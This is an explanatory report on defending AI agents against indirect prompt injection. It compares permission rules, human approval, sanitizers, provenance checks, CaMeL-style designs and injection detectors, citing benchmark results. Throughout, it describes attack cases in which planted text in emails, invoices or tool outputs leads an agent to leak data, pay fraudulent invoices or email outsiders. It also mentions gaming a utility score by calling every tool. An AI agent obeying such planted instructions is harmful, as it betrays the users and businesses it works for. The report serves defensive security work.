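OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says the setting turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and ChatGPT may no longer show images in ordinary answers. Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that live requests therefore never leave the company's controlled network, so an attacker's site receives none to log. The user gets older search results, or sometimes none.

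Lockdown Mode targets the last step of data theft, sending the data out, so a planted instruction in an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer. Connected apps also remain a risk because, in workspaces that a company manages, the mode doesn't automatically disable every app. Administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against letting even a trusted app write data unless administrators can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. An attacker could read a comment on a public bug report, for example.

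Lockdown Mode could suit the wholesaler's finance staff when they discuss confidential files in a chat window. Because it switches off agent mode, it would not suit work that depends on that feature. It also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a company that also uses Codex has to restrict that access separately.

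## How an agent's actions are checked and limited

A list of approved destinations can't stop the wholesaler's agent from deleting a supplier's records or paying a false invoice, because neither action has to send data to an unapproved address. Preventing such actions requires checking what the agent is about to do or limiting what it can do.

### Permission rules on tools and their inputs

The simplest way to limit an agent is to leave out tools it doesn't need. The wholesaler's agent has no reason to delete records, and if it has no delete tool, a planted instruction can't make it use one. When an agent needs a tool only for some purposes, a rule can restrict the tool's inputs. For example, the payment tool might accept only bank accounts already on file and amounts below £5,000.

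OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. If an agent uses a clerk's login, the database will accept anything the clerk could do, including things the clerk never asked the agent to do.

Like a destination rule, a permission rule still works after an attacker has fooled the model, but it can't take account of the reason for an action. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of an office agent and a contact named Lily. In some test tasks, the user asks the agent to email Lily. In others, the user only wants to delete a calendar entry, and a planted instruction makes the agent email her. A rule that permits her address lets the attack through, while a rule that forbids it blocks the legitimate emails.

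Progent is a research system that expresses permission rules in a small purpose-built language. On a benchmark made by the researchers who tested it, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs.

Someone also has to write the rules, which is difficult to automate. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has about 33 tools on average and has to change its plan partway through. When there was no attack, an agent using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 53.3% of tasks without a defence and 6.7% with a version of Progent that updates its rules as the agent works. Small errors in the rules accumulated until they blocked almost every useful tool. Tool Filter, which picks the relevant tools at the start of a task, did little better at 8.3% because it removed tools the agent needed later.

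Sequeira and Iqbal gave each agent one fixed set of Progent rules, which allowed 93.7% of harmless runs on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Fixed rules may well be more practical than rules that keep changing, although the two studies measured utility differently. Fixed rules also suit an agent with a narrow job, such as answering payment queries.

### Human approval and the Rule of Two

An agent has to ask a person before taking some actions that are too useful to forbid but too risky to allow automatically. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps decide when this is necessary. It advises that, until prompt injection can be detected reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to communicate externally or change something, such as by paying a false invoice.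 The last two are broader than Willison's conditions for data theft, which cover only access to private data and external communication. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta says it should be supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

In one of the company's examples, an email assistant can write to trusted recipients on its own, but a person has to approve any other draft. An agent's properties can also change during a task. It could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The wholesaler's agent needs all three properties, so under this rule a clerk would have to approve at least its emails to unfamiliar addresses.

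In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) warns that people who are constantly asked to approve an agent's actions may tire and start saying yes to everything. He notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jetlagged. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval can be disruptive or ineffective when an agent works in the background. Neither Willison nor Meta says how often people approve a bad action.

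Suppose a clerk approves 40 of an agent's emails a day and one in 4,000 is malicious. The clerk would see a malicious email about once every 100 working days, and few people would still be reading carefully after thousands of harmless ones. It is therefore better to require approval only for unusual actions, such as a change to a supplier's bank details. The request should also show the actual recipient and attachment, because a hijacked agent could describe its own email falsely.

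### The Minimizer and the Sanitizer

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put a language model on each side of the agent's tools. The Minimizer removes private information that a tool doesn't need, and the Sanitizer removes suspected instructions from what the tool returns. Neither requires any retraining of the agent's model. The process has five steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
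2. The Minimizer reads the user's request, the tool's description and the call's inputs, and deletes confidential details that the task doesn't require.
3. The tool runs with the remaining inputs.
4. The Sanitizer reads the output alongside the user's request and rewrites it without anything that looks like a planted instruction.
5. The agent reads the rewritten output and either proposes another call or finishes.

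If U is the user's request, D the tool's description and I the original inputs, the two models produce:

I′ = Minimizer(I, U, D)

O′ = Sanitizer(O, U, I′)

O is what the tool returns when it runs with I′, but the agent receives only O′. For the wholesaler, the Sanitizer should pass on the amounts in an invoice but remove the hidden request for the supplier list. The Minimizer could also prevent some accidental leaks, for example by removing other suppliers' balances from an email to one supplier.

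The table gives the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0% |
| Both | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack and raised the share of tasks completed under attack by 19 percentage points. It lowered the share completed without an attack by nine points, so an office that rarely faces attacks would mostly notice the loss. The true loss may be smaller, because each figure had a margin of error of more than five points. The researchers examined nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse with the Sanitizer, and attributed two to the Sanitizer's edits and seven to the agent's own mistakes.

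Adding the Minimizer lowered task performance by another 16 points and did not reduce attacks any further. It often deleted inputs the task needed. It might still be worth using on a few tools that handle very sensitive data, since the table doesn't include accidental leaks.

### Weak attacks and faulty scoring

Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn that their 0% attack success rate may overstate how well the defence works. The attacks in the public benchmarks are easy to recognise because they are rigid and often have telltale formatting. When the researchers tried more deceptive attacks, including some that another model had refined with knowledge of the defence, the attack success rate against the Sanitizer on AgentDojo's office-chat tasks rose from 0% to 30%.

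They also found errors in how three benchmarks work:

- In AgentDojo, some planted instructions replaced information that the task required, such as the amounts on a bill. The agent then failed even if it ignored the attack. Other tasks counted as failures if the agent sent an extra message, even when it had also sent the right one. Correcting these faults raised the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o completed under one attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.
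- Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A model could also get a perfect utility score by calling every available tool.
- InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so a defence that blocked everything would look perfect.

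Some of these faults exaggerate the damage attacks do, and weak attacks make defences look better than they are. The attack success rate of zero is therefore the least trustworthy number in the AgentDojo table. The drop in utility without an attack is more believable because it doesn't depend on how strong the attacks are or where they appear.

### Checking where each value came from

An ordinary-looking payment may be legitimate if the clerk typed the account number and fraudulent if it came from a stranger's email. Agent-Sentry, the system Sequeira and Iqbal built, uses this information, known as provenance. The agent has to report the source of every input to a tool call, such as the user's request, the company's contact list or an incoming email. The system links these reports into a graph and checks each action in up to three layers:

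1. A classifier reads 17 features of the graph, such as the share of inputs from untrusted sources and the calls that came before. It estimates the probability that the action is malicious. The system allows actions below 0.33, blocks those at 0.66 or above, and passes the rest to the next layer.
2. A list records recipients, accounts and similar values from earlier harmless runs. The system allows the action if its values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
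3. A judge reads the user's request, the proposed action and short excerpts from any untrusted source, then allows or blocks the action.

In the example of the deleted calendar entry, Lily's address came from a tool output, so the first two layers don't decide whether to allow the email. The judge blocks it because the user didn't ask for an email.

Sequeira and Iqbal tested the system on 5,380 recorded runs from their own benchmark. It allowed 96.4% of harmless runs, blocked 96.8% of attacks and consulted the judge on 3.1% of actions. They call the first figure utility, but it measures the share of harmless recorded runs the system would have allowed, not how many tasks an agent completed with the defence in place.

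The judge alone did about as well, allowing 98.0% of harmless runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. With an untuned prompt, it allowed only 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked only 75.5% of attacks. The layers are therefore only slightly more accurate than a well-tuned judge, but they depend less on its prompt and are much faster, adding about 0.07 seconds per run compared with 2.4 seconds for the judge alone.

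On the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, the same design allowed only 69.1% of harmless runs and blocked 91.2% of attacks. One reason is that those tasks provided just 126 harmless runs to learn from. Another is that their requests tend to leave every important detail to an untrusted source, as in "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill". The researchers think real users would more often state the account number themselves. But a clerk who asks an agent to answer the morning's emails also leaves most details to those emails, so the lower figures may be a better guide for the wholesaler.

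The paper's abstract gives higher figures for these tasks, 95.1% and 94.3%, from a version that uses rules instead of the classifier. The researchers tested that version on the same runs they had used to fit the rules. On runs not used for fitting, it scored 87.1% and 93.2%.

Provenance is useful because an attacker can reword an instruction more easily than hide where a value came from. Agent-Sentry blocked 91 to 92% of attacks across three wordings. It has trouble with a convincing fake invoice that contains the fraudster's account number, because the invoice has no suspicious instruction for the judge to detect. The system also relies on the agent's own model to report where values came from, and an attacker may have fooled that model. It checks these reports against the original text, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

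Agent-Sentry checks only actions, so it would miss a leak through a link or image in the agent's answer, as in EchoLeak. It would also miss leaks through web requests unless the company classified those requests as actions.

### CaMeL and information-flow control

The Minimizer, the Sanitizer and Agent-Sentry are all meant to protect a model that both reads outside content and chooses the actions. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates these two jobs. Willison proposed a similar separation in 2023.

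In CaMeL, a planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps of the task. The planning model never reads emails, documents or other tool outputs. A second, quarantined model reads those and extracts what the program needs, but it cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.

Separating the models isn't enough. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that an attacker could still make the quarantined model return a false email address, and the plan would then send a document there. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value that depends on another inherits its labels. Before each tool call, a policy (a small function written in advance) checks the labels and allows or denies the call. This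 method is called information-flow control.

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to find the accounts contact in the last email from a supplier, Marlow Paper, and send that person the balance the wholesaler owes. The planning model might write:

```
email = get_last_email("Marlow Paper")
contact = ask_quarantined("accounts contact's address", email)
balance = get_balance("Marlow Paper")
send_email(to=contact, text=balance)
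```

The interpreter then does the following:

1. It fetches the email and labels the text as coming from outside.
2. It asks the quarantined model for the contact's address. The address comes from the email, so it gets the same label.
3. It looks up the balance and labels it as company data that staff and Marlow Paper's known contacts may read.
4. It runs the policy for sending email. If the address belongs to a known contact, it sends the message. If not, it refuses or asks the clerk.

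Now suppose a fraudster forged the email. If it contains a request for the full supplier list, the plan doesn't change, because the planning model never reads the email and the program has no line that opens the list. If the email gives the fraudster's address as the accounts contact, the quarantined model may well return that address, but the policy still stops the message because the fraudster isn't allowed to read the balance. Neither protection depends on recognising the wording of an attack.

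### What CaMeL's guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent stays within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. An attacker's text can't add a step to the plan, but it can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes.

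For example, a clerk might ask the agent to send a report to the auditors if the latest email is urgent and to the sales team if it isn't. A fraudster could choose the recipient by writing "urgent" in that email. Both addresses would be labelled as trusted because they came from the clerk, even though an outsider had decided between them.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a formal analysis published in November 2026, confirms this gap and concludes that labels that follow data but not the choice between branches don't protect every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to track those choices too, but the analysis doesn't model it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also cite a finding that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some of these dependencies, particularly when a program skips a branch.

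The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the policies are right. A clerk who pastes a stranger's text into the request would expose the planning model to that text. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that asking users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

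CaMeL also does not ensure that the quarantined model's output is true. A malicious email could make the model return a false delivery date or a misleading summary, which the clerk might act on.

### What CaMeL costs

Because CaMeL writes its plan before it reads anything, the agent can't add a step when it learns something unexpected. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of the failed tasks in their tests. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points, so better planning models seem to reduce the loss. The tests used no security policies, and in practice denied calls and requests for approval could lower the success rate further.

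CaMeL did much worse on AgentDyn, where Li and colleagues found that it completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison. They had designed every task to require a change of plan, such as when a checkout page requires the agent to log in first. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. CaMeL's utility therefore depends heavily on how much of the work can be planned in advance. An agent can probably plan how to answer a routine payment query, but probably not how to investigate a disputed invoice, because each document may change what it needs to do next.

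CaMeL is also slower. Sequeira and Iqbal measured 26.6 seconds per run for CaMeL and 4.3 for Agent-Sentry on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks in that comparison, but its utility was 31.0%. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model has to write code for outputs it will never see.

The measured benefit of CaMeL also depends on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and tested them without CaMeL. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and 0% against GPT-5.5. They caution that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. The main reason to use CaMeL with the newest models is therefore to protect against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

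### Later improvements

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first agent received data about job applicants that contained a planted instruction, and included a summary in its message to a second agent. The second agent's planning model treated the whole message as a request from its user, so the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

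Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the data. This reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero in the researchers' version of AgentDojo. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

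CaMeL checks each tool call just before it runs, so it may detect a problem only after most of the task is done. CaMeLoT, an addition by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines every path through the plan before any tool runs. For example, the wholesaler could require a clerk's approval before any change to bank details. If a path breaks this rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planning model, which can write a better plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

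AgentSys keeps attackers' text away from the main model without fixing the plan in advance. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENTSYS* that planted instructions are more dangerous the earlier they arrive, because they stay in the agent's context. In four-step tasks with no defense, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived in the first step and 15.4% when they arrived in the second.

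In AgentSys, a separate worker agent handles each tool call and reads the raw output. It returns only values in an agreed format, such as a date or an amount, to the main agent, which can then decide what to do next. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 0.78%. When there was no attack, utility was 64.4%, about the same as the 63.5% for an agent with no defence. These results are promising, but they are limited evidence about open-ended work because few AgentDojo tasks require a change of plan. Important values also still need a separate check, since a fraudster's account number has the same format as a genuine one.

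### Limits by design or detectors

Willison argues for limiting what agents can do by design, because an attacker only needs to find the attacks that a detector misses. Such limits make agents less flexible. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) recommends a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A company that bought an agent to handle whatever comes up may not accept this restriction.

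Detectors are much easier to add than CaMeL. An AI firewall can scan or rewrite tool outputs without changing how the agent plans, whereas CaMeL replaces the software that runs the agent. A company that uses a ready-made agent would have to wait for the vendor to adopt a design like CaMeL's. The Sanitizer was also about 2.5 times as fast as CaMeL when Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested them on two groups of AgentDojo tasks.

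But easy installation doesn't guarantee that the agent will remain useful. The table shows Li and colleagues' results on AgentDyn with GPT-4o. The first three defences are text detectors, and the last three limit the agent's actions. DRIFT starts with a plan but can approve departures from it.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |
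| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI's detector stopped most attacks but also blocked helpful instructions, such as a request to log in. Prompt Guard 2 did not disrupt normal work but missed many attacks. When it caught one, it discarded the entire tool output, so the agent completed only 20.8% of tasks under attack. DRIFT offered the best compromise among the six, although it still stopped the agent from completing many tasks. The benchmark is small and deliberately difficult for defences that rely on an initial plan, such as CaMeL, so a company with more predictable work could expect better results from CaMeL.

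The two approaches can also be combined. The wholesaler could use fixed plans for routine payment queries and a more flexible agent for disputed invoices. A detector would reduce the number of attacks that reach the flexible agent, and permission rules would stop it from sending money or contacting a new address without a clerk's approval.

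## Detection rates and false alarms measured on agents' own data

A detector that protects an agent has to scan every tool output, and almost all of them are harmless. Its value therefore depends on how rare attacks are and how often it flags ordinary records as attacks.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents read a million tool outputs, ten of which contain injections, and the detector catches 90% of injections with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the security team has to open about 1,100 alerts for each attack it finds. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and the team would open about 12 alerts per attack.

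The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of outputs that contain an attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When π is ten in a million, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% adds one true alarm per million outputs and doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at 90% detection, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 110,000 harmless outputs.

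*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to software that searches a computer's activity logs for signs of a break-in. In the paper's example, a small network writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson believed staff would soon learn to ignore a system whose alarms were usually false, even if they had time to investigate every one.

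Ten injections per million pages is a plausible rate for the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for nearly 4,000 suspicious phrases, reviewed the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections. But the rate for a particular agent could be very different. The search missed injections with unusual wording, and the ones it found came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Many would do a company little harm, since the most common was an instruction to return random numbers. An office mailbox is also a more attractive target than a random web page, so a fraudster might send it several malicious emails in a week.

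The search phrases matched harmless text only about 13 times per million pages, yet more than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection. Most of the initial matches were also harmless in a similar scan that Google described in April 2026, so its researchers added a judge and then a human review. They found few sophisticated attacks, but the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

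*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that injection detectors need very low false-positive rates, and reports how many attacks its detector caught at four such rates. The last two columns apply these results to a million outputs containing ten attacks.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Attacks found, out of ten | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9.5 | 10,000 |
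| 0.5% | 87.8% | 8.8 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 6.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 4.8 | 500 |

Even at the strictest setting, the detector would miss half of the attacks and raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it found. Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data, which they acknowledge was a mistake, so a company should expect somewhat worse results. The test also included no tool calls.

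This detector has 8 billion parameters, nearly 30 times as many as the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard. A version with 184 million parameters caught 43.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and had no usable threshold at 0.05%. Prompt Guard caught 12.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%, although Meta had reported 71% at that rate on its own data.

A company that protects a single application may be able to detect injections better than an AI provider, whose detector also has to handle ordinary chat, which contains many requests and almost no injections. When Jacob and colleagues left chat out of the training data, their detector caught 70.9% of injections in application data, up from 53.7%, at a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

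### How false alarms block tasks

If the firewall only reports what it flags, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time. If it blocks what it flags, a false alarm may keep the agent from a record it needs, and the user's task may fail.

If a detector with a false-positive rate of f checks n harmless outputs during a task and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is:

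chance of a blocked task = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False-positive rate | 5 outputs | 20 outputs | 50 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

A false alarm rate of 1% per output would block nearly one in five tasks with 20 outputs. Blocking no more than 1% of these tasks would require a rate of about 0.05%, at which Jacob and colleagues' best detector missed half of the attacks.

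### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

These calculations are useful only with a false-positive rate measured on the text an agent reads. Zhuowen Liu of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology reports such measurements in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026). The study compared 15 downloadable detectors and two judges that also received the user's request.

Liu built the main test from AgentDojo, which supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 tasks:

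1. Run the correct calls without an attack or a language model, and record the outputs. All 339 outputs are harmless because nobody has planted anything in them.
2. Plant an attack everywhere the benchmark allows one, and run the same calls again.
3. Compare each new output with the clean version. If the two differ, the output contains an injection. If they match, it is harmless.
4. Set each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of the harmless outputs, and count how many of the injected ones it catches.

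The comparison in the third step avoids a labelling error. Liu first searched the outputs for the planted text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long passages, so the search labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

Liu repeated the test on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a retailer and an airline. It contains no attacks, so Liu added some to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write. The third test used BIPIA, an older benchmark with attacks inserted into emails, tables and programming advice, not into the outputs of an agent's tools.

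The first two columns of figures show each detector's false alarms on AgentDojo at its default threshold, and the last three show detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. Liu did not report the judges' false alarms on the clean AgentDojo outputs.

| Detector or judge | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
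| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

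PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. It caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks at its default threshold, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Some harmless outputs scored so high that raising the threshold enough to pass them also lets almost every attack through. For example, a message that only confirmed a password change scored 1.00.

A product's detection rate on one agent benchmark also poorly predicted its rate on the other. Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo but 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench. Liu measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the detectors in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For detection rates, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and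 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, and none of these was statistically significant.

False-positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, so roughly five out of six pairs of detectors ranked in the same order on both. But false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, compared with 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A company that tested it only on office email would wrongly conclude that it was safe to turn on for its agents.

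### Checking the formula against blocked tasks

Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its harmless outputs, so the results can be used to test the formula. AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 outputs each (339 / 97). With ProtectAI v2's false-positive rate of 30.1%, the formula gives a blocked-task rate of 1 − 0.699^3.5, or about 71%.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured |
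|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

The prediction is close for ProtectAI v2 but too high for PIGuard and much too high for Prompt Guard 1. Using the average number of outputs makes all the predictions slightly too high, because tasks vary in length. But this can't explain the differences between the three detectors, because they had similar false-positive rates on the same tasks.

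The likely reason is that false alarms cluster. For example, a detector that tends to wrongly flag calendar listings may flag three in one task and none in the next two. The second and third false alarms have no further effect because the first has already blocked the task. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 97 tasks. Liu's 95% intervals for the measured shares are 60 to 78% for ProtectAI v2 and 51 to 70% for PIGuard.

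The formula therefore gives a reasonable but usually pessimistic first estimate. A company that can replay its agent's past tasks should count how many are blocked instead.

### How far Liu's figures apply

All the attacks came from published benchmarks and none was adapted to a particular detector, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. AgentDojo's attacks are also unusually easy to recognise. The benchmark's scoring faults don't affect these rates because Liu didn't run an agent.

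The tools were simulations that return tidy records, while real agents also read cluttered web pages and long documents. Liu expects the absolute figures to differ in practice, but still expects the same detectors to raise too many false alarms on tool outputs and detectors built for agents to do best. That seems reasonable, since both patterns appeared on two benchmarks with different authors, tools and data formats.

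The samples were too small to measure low false-positive rates precisely. The AgentDojo detection test had 585 harmless outputs, so the 1% threshold depended on about six of them. The Llama judge's detection rate had a 95% interval of 27% to 75% because a few harmless outputs scored high. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 clean outputs, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of nearly 0.9% could do the same by chance. That rate would produce about 9,000 false alarms per million clean outputs. On τ-bench, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7%.

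Liu also set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test, which favours the detectors. The study included no commercial products because their detectors are closed. Liu used Anthropic's Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. Liu has released the code and the detectors' scores, so others can check the results.

### What the detectors' training data explains

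PIGuard's training data explains its result on BIPIA. Its developers published the data, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA texts in it, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the benchmark's training half. Liu's main results use only attacks from the test half, none of which were in the data. But the attacks in both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of email and table, so PIGuard was trained on material very similar to the test.

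PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench's product names, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. With only nine attacks in the second group, the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard detect it in an unfamiliar kind of text.

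Horizon-Labs, by contrast, was trained on five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found none of the three benchmarks' test attacks in those datasets, yet Horizon-Labs had the highest detection rate on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The evidence fits this conclusion well, but only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough published data to check, and Liu searched only for exact copies.

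An earlier comparison shows how a benchmark score can mislead a buyer. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by the organisation behind Firefox, published *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*. Its researchers tested ten detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables. PIGuard caught 96% of the email attacks and 94% of the table attacks, and the researchers recommended it as a strong defence against indirect injection. Washington University in St. Louis, where some of PIGuard's developers work, then publicised the result in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*.

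The harmless texts in Mozilla.ai's test were a poor match for the attacks. BIPIA supplied only attacks, so the researchers took the harmless texts from WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts. Because the test had no harmless emails or tables, a detector could have separated the two groups by format alone. The published figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. This false alarm rate was easy to overlook because half of the texts in the email test were attacks, so 79% of the detector's alarms were real. If only ten in a million texts were attacks, the same rates would produce more than 25,000 false alarms for every attack found.

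Another detector in that test, Sentinel, caught 82% of the email attacks but only 2% of those in tables. This is further evidence that detection rates depend heavily on the form of the text.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect of familiar test data more systematically. Fomin, who works for the AI-security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text and trained probes on the internal states of four open-weight models. Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out, whereas the usual test sets aside some examples from every dataset.

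On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on a dataset the probe had not trained on. Across the four models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The change was worse than average for some kinds of text. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron's office emails, all of them harmless, when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not. The wholesaler would be in the second situation if it bought a detector that had never trained on its kind of email.

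One reason is that many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text. A probe that learns to recognise Enron's email format can label every Enron message correctly without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time, so clues to the source were plentiful. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. But the clues may not be the whole cause, because removing the most obvious ones hardly changed the results.

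Results for one detector can therefore vary widely between tests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of English attacks in Meta's own jailbreak test, and between 10.4% and 69.4% of the injections in Liu's three tests. In Fomin's collection, it caught 37.3% of indirect injections with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. These results don't contradict one another, because the tests measure different things, but the wholesaler couldn't use any one of them alone to predict how many malicious invoices the detector would catch.

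### How format and subject matter cause false alarms

Tool outputs often contain field names, brackets and other markup that software uses to organise data. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and kept only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in its detection rate. Removing web markup from the description pages of software projects lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate on those pages from 24.6% to 5.6%.

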